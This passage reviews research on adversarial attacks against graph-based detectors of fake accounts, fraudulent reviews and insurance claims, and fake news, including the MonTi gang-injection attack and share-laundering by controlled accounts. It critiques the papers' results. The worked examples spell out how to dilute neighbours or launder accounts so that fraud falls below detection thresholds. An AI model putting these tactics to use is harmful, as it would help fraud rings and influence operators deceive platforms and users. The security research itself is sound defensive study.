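Wang and Gong used linearised belief propagation as a surrogate for other detectors, then ran those detectors on the altered graph. They also compared their attack with Nettack, which Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann designed for graph convolutional networks, a standard type of GNN, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018).

Nettack aims to change one node's classification at a time. It trains a simplified, linear surrogate of the network and uses it to find the edge or feature changes that most favour a wrong class. Because Zügner and colleagues worried that limiting the number of changes would not be enough to hide an attack, Nettack also requires the distribution of neighbour counts across nodes to stay statistically similar to the original. It can change the target directly or act only through other nodes, such as hijacked accounts.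 Its attacks also work as poisoning, which the researchers tested by retraining the network on the altered graph.

Both attacks could make the same number of changes to the Facebook graph. The table shows the share of protected fakes that each detector missed.

| Detector | No attack | Wang and Gong's attack | Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised belief propagation | 0 | 0.94 | 0.22 |
| Propagation with learned edge weights | 0 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
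| Ordinary belief propagation | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Random walks | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| LINE | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Graph convolutional network | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.64 |

LINE learns a list of numbers for each account from its connections, and a separate classifier uses the list to label the account. Wang and Gong count LINE as a GNN, although, unlike the networks described earlier, it does not combine neighbours' features.

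Wang and Gong's attack transferred almost fully to other propagation methods, which all treat a link to a genuine account as evidence that an account is genuine. Learning the edge weights gave no real protection. Each attack worked best on the kind of detector it was designed for, though Nettack's advantage on the graph convolutional network was modest. Nettack took nine hours, compared with ten seconds for Wang and Gong's attack, and was too slow for the other three graphs.

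On the Twitter graph, the other propagation methods missed 80 to 82 per cent of a connected group of fakes when every edge change was assigned the same cost. None of the GNNs could run on that graph, and the graph convolutional network could not run on Epinions either, so the evidence that the attack transfers to GNNs comes from small graphs with synthetic fakes. Some of these detectors also performed poorly before the attack. DeepWalk, which is similar to LINE, missed 55 per cent of randomly chosen fakes on Epinions without the attack and 65 per cent with it.

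Later work on GNNs helps explain when attacks transfer. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) studies attacks that change nodes' features, not their edges. It splits each attack into a part that depends only on the graph and a part that depends on the attacked network's learned weights. On Cora-ML, a graph of scientific papers, different networks learned similar weights, and the attack did nearly the same damage to all of them. On graphs with yes-or-no features, the weights differed, and only 21 to 69 per cent of the damage carried over.

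The choice of targets can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) retested Nettack and six other attacks in more than 453,000 experiments. Earlier studies usually included too few nodes with many neighbours, which are harder to attack. With more varied targets and one change allowed per target, Nettack changed the graph convolutional network's verdict on about 30 per cent of nodes in Cora, another graph of scientific papers. A simple method that uses no surrogate and picks nodes by their features and number of neighbours did so for 13 per cent.

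### Why the detector missed nothing on Twitter

A detector that flags every account has a miss rate of 0, so a miss rate of 0 before the attack does not by itself show that the detector was good. In *SybilFrame*, Gao, Gong and colleagues (2015) ran SybilBelief on the same Twitter graph and found that it missed no fakes because it flagged every account, including the genuine ones. Wang and Gong give false positive rates for the three smaller graphs but not for Twitter.

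Wang and Gong's detector must have had a similar problem, though perhaps a milder one, judging by other results on the graph. They used the published SybilSCAR code. *SybilFuse* (2018) reports that SybilSCAR, also trained on 3,000 accounts of each kind, ranked a random fake above a random genuine account 74 per cent of the time. If a threshold catches every fake, then every fake outranks every genuine account below the threshold. At most 74 per cent of genuine accounts can therefore be below it, and the detector must flag at least 26 per cent. With about 19 million active accounts, that would be roughly 5 million accounts. Wang and Gong's figure covers only the 100 protected fakes in each test, so the true share of genuine accounts flagged could be somewhat lower.

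Half of the suspended accounts in the Twitter graph had no suspended friends. If such an account was not in the training data, it could have a positive score only if at least one of its friends did. The average suspended account had about 127 genuine friends, and 90 per cent of attack edges went to 3 per cent of genuine users. Gao and colleagues suspect that these users were celebrities who follow back anyone who follows them.

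A platform could not act on 5 million false alarms, but it could still use the ranking. On a larger version of the graph, with 41.7 million users, Wang and colleagues found that Twitter had suspended 95.8 per cent of the 10,000 accounts that SybilSCAR ranked as most suspicious. Moderators would check the top of the ranking first, so a more useful test of the attack would measure how many fakes it moves out of the top, rather than how many end up with negative scores. The attack lowers scores, so it would probably move some out, but the 0.82 to 0.88 reported for Twitter does not measure how many.

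### Suspension as a label

Twitter's suspensions are also an imperfect record of which accounts were fake. Gao and colleagues checked the 100 accounts that their detector, SybilFrame, ranked most suspicious. Twitter had suspended 71 of them, and 24 of the 29 still active looked fake. Many of these 24 had the same profile picture and had posted links about making money around 5 July 2009. Accounts like these could count as genuine in the tests, which would inflate any false positive rate. If they end up in the training data, the detector could also be trained on wrong labels.

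Every protected fake on Twitter was an account that Twitter had suspended, so the tests cannot show how the attack would work for fakes that Twitter had failed to catch. Some of the suspended accounts may also have been hijacked accounts or individual spammers, rather than one of many accounts run by a single operator.

### Whether the costs are realistic

Wang and Gong say that their cost values "may not have semantic meanings" and only represent different scenarios. The values of 1, 10 and 100 put the changes in a plausible order, but real costs would differ.

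Hijacking an account takes effort once, and linking it to many fakes then takes almost none, but each of those links costs 10 in the model. Deleting an edge costs as much as adding it, although an operator can unfriend a genuine user without effort. The attack also relies heavily on the 100 compromised accounts. When Wang and Gong protected random fakes on Twitter, the 1,855 changes cost 26,550 in total, so fewer than 250 of them can have involved genuine users outside the compromised group.

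The model also assumes that anyone the operator approaches will accept if the operator pays the cost. If users accepted 26 per cent of requests from fakes, as they did on Renren, a fake would need to send about 77 requests to gain 20 genuine friends, and a detector like Renren's could detect the 57 refusals. The attack also depends on particular people accepting, because it selects accounts with strongly negative scores. Users who accept everyone are easy to befriend, but they probably have many fake friends already, which pushes their scores up and makes a tie to them less useful.

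*Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (2026) limits the size of the boundary between the attacker's nodes and the genuine ones, instead of measuring the attacker's effort by counting edges. This limit may suit hijacked accounts better, because an operator who controls one can attach many fakes to it with little extra work.

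## Fraud gangs that add accounts to review, news and insurance graphs

Wang and Gong's attack hid fake accounts by changing edges between existing accounts. A gang of fraudsters can also add nodes by posting reviews, publishing articles or filing claims, and connect them to the ones it wants to protect. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) simulated attacks by such gangs on three GNNs built to detect fraud. These GNNs are a harder test of the attack than ordinary ones because they are designed to catch fraudsters who hide among genuine users.

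### Why fraud graphs defeat ordinary GNNs

Fraudulent nodes are rare, and on many graphs they link mostly to genuine ones. Zhuo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Partitioning Message Passing for Graph Fraud Detection*, call these the fundamental problems of using GNNs to detect fraud.

Both problems appear in a set of 45,954 Yelp reviews of hotels and restaurants that researchers often use as a benchmark. Yelp's own filter marked 14.5 per cent of the reviews as spam. The graph links two reviews if the same user wrote them, or if they cover the same product and either give the same star rating or appeared in the same month. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measures how many of a fake review's neighbours are also fake. *Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs* (Wang, Feng and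 colleagues, 2023) reports higher figures for what appears to be the same measure.

| Reason for the link | Links | Fake neighbours, Dou and colleagues | Fake neighbours, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same author | 49,315 | 90% | 91% |
| Same product and month | 573,616 | 5% | 18% |
| Same product and star rating | 3,402,743 | 5% | 19% |

Both sets of figures are bad for a detector that averages over neighbours. The toy detector weighs a node's own suspicion and its neighbours' mean suspicion equally, with a threshold of 0.6. If a fake review had a suspicion of 0.8, and its neighbours had 0.9 if fake and 0.1 if genuine, it would score about 0.47 with 5 per cent fake neighbours and 0.53 with 19 per cent. The detector would miss the review in both cases, even without an attack.

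The low shares of fake neighbours are weaker evidence that fraudsters camouflage their links than Dou and colleagues suggest. If links formed at random, about 14.5 per cent of a fake review's neighbours would be fake, because that is the share of fakes in the data. Reviewers also don't choose most of these links. For example, anyone who reviews a restaurant in May is linked to everyone else who reviewed it that month.

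In Dou and colleagues' tests on Yelp, four general-purpose GNNs had an AUC between 0.50 and 0.58. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item, so these networks did little better than guessing. Giving them eight times as many labelled reviews did not help. But the result depends on the set-up, since Choi and colleagues later trained GraphSAGE, one of the four, to an AUC of 0.85 on almost the same reviews. GraphSAGE can keep a node's own description separate from its neighbours' average, which may be why it can cope with misleading neighbours when trained well.

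### Three detectors built for fraud

CARE-GNN, Dou and colleagues' detector, drops unhelpful neighbours before averaging the rest. A small network predicts how likely each node is to be fraudulent from its features alone, and two nodes count as similar if their predictions are close. For each type of link, CARE-GNN ranks a node's neighbours by similarity and keeps the top share, initially half. During training, it raises that share by 0.02 whenever the kept neighbours are more similar on average than in the previous round, and otherwise lowers it by 0.02. It stops adjusting the share once the value only moves back and forth. CARE-GNN reached an AUC of 0.76 on Yelp, where the best competing detector reached 0.62.

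The same method reached 0.90 on a graph of Amazon reviewers, but the small network did about as well without the graph. The labels are also rough, because Dou and colleagues counted users as fraudulent if fewer than 20 per cent of their votes from other customers were "helpful".

CARE-GNN keeps a share of the neighbours rather than a fixed number, so a gang can get ordinary-looking neighbours past the filter by adding enough of them. Suppose the fake review at 0.8 has four fake neighbours at 0.9 and four genuine ones at 0.1. A filter that keeps half retains the four fakes, and the review scores 0.85. If the gang adds 14 ordinary-looking neighbours, the filter must keep 11 of 22. It keeps the four fakes and seven ordinary nodes, and the score falls just below 0.6. Without the filter, three added neighbours would have been enough, so filtering makes dilution harder but does not prevent it.

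*Pick and Choose* (Liu, Ao and colleagues, 2021) addresses the rarity of fraud. The researchers worked with Alibaba on data from a credit service in which genuine customers outnumbered defaulters by more than 100 to 1. A model can be right more than 99 per cent of the time on such data by labelling everyone genuine, so training tends to produce a model that does this. Their detector, PC-GNN, is more likely to pick training nodes from rarer classes, so that it trains on similar numbers of fraud and genuine nodes. It then removes each node's least similar neighbours, much as CARE-GNN does. During training, it also links known fraud nodes to other known fraud nodes that look similar, because fraudsters may avoid dealing with one another.

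On the July 2018 credit data, PC-GNN had an AUC of 0.82, against 0.78 for CARE-GNN and 0.61 for a standard graph convolutional network. Without balanced picking, PC-GNN flagged nobody. Balanced picking also accounts for much of the gain on Yelp. When Liu and colleagues added only this step to GraphSAGE, its AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.78, close to the full PC-GNN's 0.80.

GAGA, by Wang, Feng and colleagues, keeps all of a node's neighbours, sorts them into known fraud, known genuine and unlabelled, and averages each group separately. It does this for direct neighbours, for neighbours of neighbours and for each type of link. A transformer, the kind of network used in modern language models, then learns how much weight to give each average. If a gang surrounds a fake review with new accounts, those accounts have no labels yet, so they change only the unlabelled average.

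GAGA had an AUC of 0.94 on Yelp, against 0.89 for the next best method. On a Baidu graph of 13 million websites it reached 0.99, against 0.97. But GAGA needs many labels to do this well. The 0.94 on Yelp was with 40 per cent of reviews labelled, and the AUC fell to 0.88 with 10 per cent and to 0.70 with 1 per cent. When a node has almost no labelled neighbours, as in new gangs that operate away from known fraud, nearly all its neighbours fall into the unlabelled group and GAGA works like an ordinary averaging GNN.

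### Training against spammers who want higher ratings

Researchers judge these detectors by how accurately they sort reviews, but a dishonest business pays for ratings and sales. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector called Nash-Detect around the spammer's own goal. They took a formula from earlier marketing research on Yelp, in which a product's revenue depends on its rating and on the opinions of "elite" members, whose frequent, good reviews earn them more prominence:

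$$f(v) = 0.035\,\big(\bar r_v - \bar r\big) + 0.036\,\bar r^{\,\text{elite}}_v + 1$$

Here $\bar r_v$ is the average rating of product $v$, $\bar r$ is the average over all products, and $\bar r^{\,\text{elite}}_v$ is the average rating that elite members gave $v$. The "practical effect" of a spam campaign is the increase in $f$ that remains after the platform removes the spam it detects.

Suppose a restaurant has 20 reviews that average three stars, including two by elite members that also average three. If five new accounts each add a five-star review, the average rises to 3.4 and revenue rises by 0.014. If five elite accounts post the same reviews instead, the elite average also rises from 3 to 4.4, and revenue rises by 0.065, more than four times as much. A detector can therefore catch hundreds of reviews from new accounts and score very high on accuracy while preventing almost none of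 the damage.

The simulations confirmed this. Four of the five detectors that the researchers tried barely reduced the practical effect, even as they caught up to 80 per cent of the fake reviews. Against one strategy, FRAUDAR, which searches for dense groups, cut the effect from about 4.9 to 1.4. But the effect stayed at 4.9 when the spammer picked elite accounts at random, presumably because this kept the group too sparse to stand out. A spammer who knows which detector a site uses can pick the strategy that detector handles worst.

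Nash-Detect therefore trains a weighted mixture of the five detectors in a game:

$$\min_{q}\,\max_{p}\,\sum_{v}\max\{0,\ \text{PE}(v;p,q)\}$$

The spammer chooses the mix $p$ of five strategies to maximise the total practical effect, PE, over the targeted products, and the platform chooses its detector weights $q$ to minimise it. In each of 50 rounds, the simulated spammer picks a strategy for every target and posts the reviews, and the platform removes the 1 per cent of reviews that look most suspicious. The spammer then shifts towards the strategies that worked well. The platform adjusts its weights, counting each missed review in proportion to the revenue it moved, so one missed review from an elite account matters more than many from throwaway accounts.

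The platform's weights on its detectors settled while the spammer's weights on its strategies kept shifting, and the resulting mixture of detectors did better in its worst case than any single detector. In a test with new spam accounts, spam also had the smallest average effect against the mixture on two of three Yelp datasets. On the third, FRAUDAR alone did better, because more of the test accounts were elite members with over 100 reviews, and their spam formed large dense blocks. The mixture was trained against only five handwritten strategies, each adding reviews from one account at a time, and Dou and colleagues note that a spammer might use a different one.

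### How MonTi simulates a gang

MonTi, the attack that Choi and colleagues designed, learns its strategy instead. The gang knows the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, and it acts after the detector has been trained. It cannot alter existing nodes or the edges between them. It can add nodes, choose their features, and connect them to one another and to existing nodes. Its aim is:

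$$\min_{G'}\ \sum_{t \in T} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{detector flags } t \text{ in } G'\,\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |V_{\text{in}}| \le \Delta,\ \ |E_{\text{in}}| \le \eta$$

$G'$ is the graph after the attack, and $T$ is the set of fraudulent nodes that the gang wants to protect. The bracket equals 1 for each node in $T$ that the detector still flags. $V_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{in}}$ are the added nodes and edges, and $\Delta$ and $\eta$ are their budgets.

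The number of flagged nodes changes only in whole steps, so gradient-based training cannot minimize it directly. MonTi instead trains on a surrogate detector and reduces the gap between each protected node's fraud score and its genuine score. Once a node passes as genuine, its gap counts as zero and no longer affects training. Wang and Gong's attack kept rewarding lower scores even for accounts that had already passed.

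Earlier injection attacks usually added one node at a time, chose its features first and its edges afterwards, and gave every added node the same number of edges. MonTi plans all of them together:

1. It collects the protected nodes' neighbours and neighbours of neighbours, and keeps up to 128 that look most useful to connect to.
2. It feeds the protected nodes, these candidates and a set of blank new nodes into a transformer, which updates its description of each node in the light of all the others.
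3. From the results it produces the features of every new node and a score for every possible new edge at the same time.
4. It gives each new node one edge to a protected node, then spends the rest of the edge budget on the highest-scoring pairs anywhere.

When a gang shares one budget, one added node may receive many edges and another only one. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim prove that a gang with a shared budget never needs a higher average budget per member to make the graph useless to a detector than a gang whose members all have the same separate limit.

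Choi and colleagues ran the attack on three graphs. In the news graph, each node is an article, and two articles are linked if several of the same Twitter users shared both. The Yelp graph is the one described above, with its three kinds of link merged into one. The insurance graph comes from an unnamed company, whose experts defined the links between claims.

| | News articles | Yelp reviews | Insurance claims |
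|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 16,488 | 45,900 | 122,792 |
| Fraudulent nodes | 3,898 | 6,656 | 1,264 |
| Gangs | 2,438 | 1,435 | 380 |
| Average gang size in the test | 11.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Average nodes added per gang | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| Average edges added per gang | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |

The attack budgets are small relative to the whole graph but large relative to the gang. The average news gang adds more than four articles for each one it protects, and each added article gets about 45 edges.

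### Results against a hidden detector

In the most realistic test, MonTi was trained on an ordinary graph convolutional network and then used to attack each of the three fraud detectors, none of which had been used in its training. The table shows the share of the gangs' nodes that each detector missed.

| Detector | News, before | News, after | Yelp, before | Yelp, after | Insurance, before | Insurance, after |
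|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARE-GNN | 48% | 88% | 30% | 56% | 16% | 19% |
| PC-GNN | 56% | 89% | 59% | 94% | 16% | 20% |
| GAGA | 22% | 41% | 28% | 30% | 16% | 27% |

CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, which filter neighbours one by one, did badly on news and reviews. GAGA did better on both, and its results barely changed on Yelp, as its separate averages would suggest. On the insurance graph, the rises were small for CARE-GNN and PC-GNN but 12 percentage points for GAGA. Each insurance claim has 1,611 features that can take only fixed values, and the average gang could add only 130 edges, so an attacker had fewer options.

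Hiding the type of detector did not always protect it. On Yelp, CARE-GNN missed 56 per cent of gang reviews when MonTi trained on a graph convolutional network, but only 32 per cent when it trained on another copy of CARE-GNN. For PC-GNN the figures were 94 and 70 per cent. Surrogates that discard neighbours may be harder to learn from, and an attack on a plain averaging network apparently works on most networks that average. GAGA was the exception, missing more on all three graphs when MonTi trained on a copy of GAGA (38 rather than 30 per cent on Yelp).

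Choi and colleagues also tested MonTi on the news graph with one part changed at a time. When they replaced its invented features with those of random existing articles, CARE-GNN still missed 78 per cent of the gangs' articles, but GAGA missed only 26 per cent. When they kept the invented features but placed the edges at random, CARE-GNN missed 80 per cent and GAGA 39 per cent. When they gave every added node the same number of edges, the detectors missed 87 and 42 per cent, within two points of the full method. Most of the damage to filtering detectors such as CARE-GNN therefore came from adding many nodes around the gang, and the flexible edge budget contributed little, while the features mattered most against GAGA.

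The attack barely affected other nodes. CARE-GNN's error rate on the rest of the news articles was 18.7 per cent both before and after it. Unlike Wang and Gong's attack, MonTi would therefore not alert a platform by causing more false alarms.

### Larger gangs

The news gangs fall into three groups by reach, meaning the gang's articles plus all the articles directly linked to them.

| Reach | Gangs | CARE-GNN missed | PC-GNN missed | GAGA missed |
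|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 articles | 277 | 48% → 59% | 54% → 62% | 16% → 28% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 316 | 51% → 83% | 58% → 86% | 12% → 28% |
| Over 1,000 | 316 | 55% → 99% | 61% → 98% | 29% → 56% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are especially dangerous to GNN-based detectors. They argue that CARE-GNN and PC-GNN miss groups that act together because these detectors check neighbours individually for disguise.

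The difference in budgets is a simpler explanation. Each news gang could add nodes equal to 5 per cent of its reach, up to a cap based on the average gang. A gang with a reach of 10 or less could add a single article, and one with a reach of 1,000 could add 50. The top group must have averaged more than 52, since the overall average was 52. Big gangs did better partly because the experiment gave them budgets many times larger. Choi and colleagues reasonably defend the rule by saying that bigger gangs have more resources, but the table cannot separate the effect of a gang's size from the effect of its budget.

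Reach is also an imperfect measure of size. The average article in this graph has about 470 neighbours, so a few widely shared articles can have a combined reach above 1,000. The clearest evidence that gangs can benefit from small additions comes from the smallest group, where adding one article with only a few edges raised the share that CARE-GNN missed by 11 percentage points and the share that GAGA missed by 12.

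### How much the starting point matters

The filtering detectors did poorly on the news graph even before the attack. CARE-GNN missed 48 per cent of the gangs' articles and PC-GNN 56 per cent, while GAT, an ordinary GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour, missed 11 per cent. Their AUCs were 0.86, 0.78 and 0.95. Linked articles on this graph are probably alike more often than linked reviews are, so a filter designed for deceptive neighbours discards useful ones. The attack raised CARE-GNN's miss rate from 48 to 88 per cent, but a news site with these options would have had little reason to choose CARE-GNN. GAT was also vulnerable, since MonTi raised its miss rate from 11 to 94 per cent after training on another GAT.

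The study's best evidence that gangs can hurt a good detector comes from GAGA. It was as accurate as GAT on clean news data, but its miss rate nearly doubled under attack, from 22 to 41 per cent.

False alarms would also limit the use of these detectors on a real site. On the clean Yelp graph, GAGA misclassified 15 per cent of the reviews outside the gangs, most of which are genuine, and CARE-GNN misclassified 23 per cent. Only the insurance detectors were accurate enough to use without much checking. They misclassified about 0.5 per cent of the claims outside the gangs, and the attack barely affected two of the three.

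The definition of a gang also affects the results. On the news graph, a gang is all the fake articles that one user tweeted. That user may have colluded with the publishers, but may equally be someone who believes and shares many false stories. The gangs also overlap. The 909 gangs in the test have about 10,500 members in total, but the test data contain only about 1,560 fake articles, so each article is counted nearly seven times on average. The results therefore describe widely shared articles better than typical ones.

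### What a real gang could copy

In MonTi, the gang can see every node and edge in the graph. An outsider could collect Yelp's public reviews but could see almost nothing of an insurer's claims graph. Unlike Wang and Gong, Choi and colleagues did not test their attack with part of the graph hidden, so how quickly it would fail in that case is unknown.

The attack also adds edges wherever they help most, which real gangs often cannot do. The attacker chooses about 83 links for the average added Yelp review, but on Yelp the graph's rules create the links, whether or not they help the gang. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim handle this by letting a simulated attacker change only the underlying fact, such as a review's author, and then rebuilding the links that follow from it. On the news graph, each edge requires the same group of users to share both articles, and the graph keeps only the strongest 5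 per cent of these edges, plus those needed to keep it connected. A publisher would need many cooperative accounts to create 45 of them for each new article, which leads to attacks on the sharing itself.

Merging all links into one type removes information that these detectors were built to use. On Yelp, links between reviews by the same author make up about 1 per cent of the total, but nine in ten of the reviews they connect to a fake review are also fake. After the merger, they are lost among 3.8 million links that carry little information. Same-author links are also the hardest to exploit, because a fraudster would have to take over a genuine user's account to link to that user's reviews. With separate link types, GAGA had reached an AUC of 0.94 on Yelp, compared with 0.90 in Choi and colleagues' single-type version. Different splits of the data may explain part of the gap, but a platform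 that keeps its link types separate would probably be harder to fool than these results suggest. Choi and colleagues plan to extend MonTi to several link types.

Some of the simplifications favour the defender. For example, MonTi attacks a detector that has finished training, so the results leave out any further harm from retraining on the altered graph. Training MonTi on the news graph took about 26 minutes on a single consumer graphics card, so a real gang's main expense would be creating and connecting the nodes.

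### Added nodes that look ordinary

MonTi's objective counts only the protected nodes, so it includes no penalty if the platform notices the added ones. Real fraudsters would care, because moderators who spot 52 suspicious articles can delete them and check what they were connected to. The attack relies on adding many nodes, so an anomaly detector is also likely to find signs of it.

Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap in *JANUS* by adding two penalties to an injection attack. The first grows with the distance between an added node's features and those of well-connected, ordinary nodes near the target. The second comes from a separate network trained to tell altered graphs from real ones, which the attacker must learn to fool. This second penalty is meant to stop a series of additions that each look normal from forming an abnormal pattern together.

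On a graph of products that customers bought together, a standard anomaly detector had an AUC of 0.90 at finding the nodes added by an earlier disguised attack, but only 0.48, no better than guessing, at finding those added by JANUS. On a graph of scientific papers, where JANUS added one node with one edge for each target, the share of misclassified papers rose from 25 to 67 per cent, but only to 43 per cent when the researchers removed both penalties. Zhang and colleagues conclude that looking natural makes an attack more effective. A plausible reason is that a network responds most predictably to the kinds of node it saw in training.

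That evidence does not carry over directly to fraud. The graphs tested sort papers and products into between 3 and 35 subjects, and an attack succeeds if it moves a node into any wrong subject, whereas a fraudster must be classified as "genuine". None of the detectors attacked was built for fraud either. Against CARE-GNN, an added node that resembles its genuine surroundings would look unlike the fraudster it is meant to protect, so the filter would rank it last. A gang would then need to add many such nodes to get some past the filter, which makes the group easier to spot even if each member looks ordinary. Research on hiding added nodes has continued on general benchmarks. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, published in July 2026, trains its attacker by trial and error against several widely used GNNs on four such datasets, and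 reports higher success than earlier methods.

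## Fake news detectors that look at who shared a post

The news graph that MonTi attacked links two articles when the same people shared both. Other fake news detectors include those people as nodes in the graph, or use the conversation under a post. Someone who controls accounts can change any of these graphs without publishing a new article, because people can usually share or reply to a post without approval.

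### Why sharing patterns carry information about truth

Social-context detectors use one large graph whose nodes are users and news posts, with an edge between each user and every post that user has shared. A GNN labels the post nodes. Propagation detectors build a separate tree for each post, with the post at the root and its replies and reposts branching off it, and a GNN labels each tree as a whole.

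Both graphs give only indirect evidence of whether a story is true. They help because people tend to share news that fits their existing views, so false stories often spread among the same groups of people, and because bots and paid accounts push some stories, as Wang, Dou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement*. Trees also contain information about whether users support or dispute a claim, according to Jin, Zhang and colleagues in *Backdoor Attack on Propagation-based Rumor Detectors*. If many of the people replying dispute a claim, that is some evidence against it.

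Suppose 40 people share a new post, and 30 of them have previously shared several stories that fact-checkers rejected. A detector can reasonably flag the post as suspicious, however well written it is. It would also flag a true story that spread through the same 40 people, because its evidence comes from who shared the story rather than from what the story claims.

### What the simulated attacker may do

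Wang and colleagues attacked the graph of users and posts. They considered trees impractical to attack because an operator would need to have many accounts share one post, which simple outlier checks would detect. Their attacker controls some accounts and can make them share more posts. It cannot edit posts or use anyone else's account, and it cannot delete old shares because a platform may keep a record of them.

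The attack takes place after training. The attacker knows what type of GNN the detector is but not its weights, and therefore practises on a surrogate of the same type. Wang and colleagues also assume that the attacker sees the whole graph, including which posts are labelled fake. They call this realistic because social media data are public, which is truer of shares than of a platform's own labels. The objective is

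$$\max_{U_c,\,E_a}\ \sum_{v \in V_T} \mathbb{1}\big[f(v) \neq y_v\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |U_c| \le \Delta_u,\ \ |E_a| \le \Delta_e$$

$V_T$ is the set of target posts, $y_v$ is the true label of post $v$, and $f(v)$ is the detector's prediction for $v$ on the altered graph. $U_c$ is the set of controlled accounts, $E_a$ is the set of added shares, and $\Delta_u$ and $\Delta_e$ are their respective budgets.

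Influence campaigns use several kinds of account. Bots are cheap, but each has little influence. Cyborgs are accounts that a person registers and software partly runs. Crowd workers are people paid per campaign, who cost the most and have credible histories. Wang and colleagues picked real users from two Twitter datasets to play these roles:

| Account type | Users who play it | Accounts, Politifact | Accounts, Gossipcop | New shares each |
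|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Shared one post | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cyborg | Shared more than 10 posts | 50 | 500 | 3 |
| Crowd worker | Shared more than 20 posts, all real news | 20 | 100 | 5 |

The datasets are named after the fact-checking sites that labelled the news. The Politifact graph has 581 posts, 276,277 users and about 1.07 million shares, so the full budget of 350 new shares adds only about 0.03%. Gossipcop has 10,333 posts and about 3.1 million shares, and the budget is 3,000 new shares.

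Each account type has its own agent, a program that learns by trial and error which account should share which post. The agent computes a numerical description of each account and post from their surroundings in the graph, then combines the two to estimate how useful the share would be. A central controller merges the agents' choices in fixed proportions. Once they have used up their budgets, all three agents receive the same reward, +1 for each target the surrogate misclassifies and −1 for each it classifies correctly, so no agent gains by working against the others. Other researchers later reused this design against social bot detectors.

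### Sharing reliable news to hide a false story

In a direct attack, an account with a good record shares the false story. In an indirect attack, accounts that have already shared the false story then share reliable news. Wang and colleagues focused on indirect attacks, which they expected real operators to prefer because they change nothing on the post that moderators are watching.

The toy detector shows why this can work. Here it averages a post's own suspicion with the average suspicion of its sharers, and it flags scores of 0.6 or higher. An account's suspicion is the average suspicion of the posts it has shared. If a false story with a suspicion of 0.8 has four sharers, and each has also shared another false story with a suspicion of 0.9, then each sharer has a suspicion of 0.85. The story scores 0.825, so the detector flags it.

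If the operator controls all four accounts and has each one share four reliable stories that score 0.1, each account's suspicion falls to (0.8 + 0.9 + 4 × 0.1) / 6 = 0.35. The false story now scores 0.575 and passes, although none of the 16 new shares involves it. If the story had 40 sharers like these and the operator controlled four of them, its score would fall only to 0.80.

### The Politifact results

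The table shows the share of fake Politifact targets that each detector got wrong after the attack. GCN stands for graph convolutional network.

| Attack | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shares | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Random new accounts | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Bots only | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Cyborgs only | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Crowd workers only | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| All three, cooperating | 0.92 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

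Wang and colleagues report improvements over random shares of 51 per cent for GCN, 58 per cent for GAT and 54 per cent for GraphSAGE. These figures are too low because the paper divides the gain by the attack's score instead of the baseline's, which it uses for Gossipcop. The correct gains are 104, 136 and 115 per cent, or 47, 19 and 15 percentage points.

But the scores also count posts that the detector would have got wrong without any attack. GAT was 86 per cent accurate on Politifact, so it already got about 14 per cent of posts wrong, the same as its score of 0.14 under random shares. GraphSAGE was 80 per cent accurate. If it made mistakes equally often on fake and real posts, its error rate was already about 20 per cent, and the cooperating agents raised it by only about 8 points. The attack clearly damaged GCN. The evidence that it damaged the other two is much weaker than success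 rates of 0.33 and 0.28 suggest, especially as there were only 62 targets.

Cooperation made little difference against GCN, where cyborgs alone reached 0.91. It appears to have helped against GAT, but the three agents together were allowed 350 shares, compared with 150 for cyborgs and 100 for each of the other two types. The extra shares may explain some of the gain.

The description of the experiment also leaves it unclear what produced these numbers. An indirect attack requires accounts that have already shared the target, but the crowd workers had shared only real news, so none of them can have shared a fake target. The random baseline added shares directly to the targets, so the comparison mixes two kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues also report that GAT got 33 per cent of targets wrong when its initial score was between 0.5 and 0.7, close to the threshold, and 18 per cent otherwise.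 The main figure for GAT is also 0.33, so it probably describes mostly borderline posts.

The same attack can make reliable news look fake. On Gossipcop, GCN misclassified 89 per cent of the real posts that the agents targeted, compared with 22 per cent under random shares. An operator could therefore use a few accounts to discredit a genuine publisher.

### A rerun with different numbers

Zeng, Peng and Li (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information*, reran Wang and colleagues' 2023 attack from its published code, with the same datasets and budgets. The attack fooled GCN on 21 per cent of fake Politifact posts, compared with the 92 per cent originally reported. The results for GAT (30 per cent) and GraphSAGE (35 per cent) were close to the originals. Random shares fooled GCN 9 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent in the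 original results.

On Gossipcop, the difference was reversed for GAT. The attack fooled it on 80 per cent of one of the two kinds of news, fake or real, while the original figures were 21 and 18 per cent.

Part of the gap may come from the type of attack. In a case that Zeng and colleagues describe, the 2023 agents shared the target post directly, and Wang and colleagues had found direct attacks weaker than indirect ones against GCN. The two teams may also have trained their detectors differently. Either way, the rerun contradicts the original conclusion that GCN is unusually fragile, since GCN was the least vulnerable of the three detectors on fake Politifact posts.

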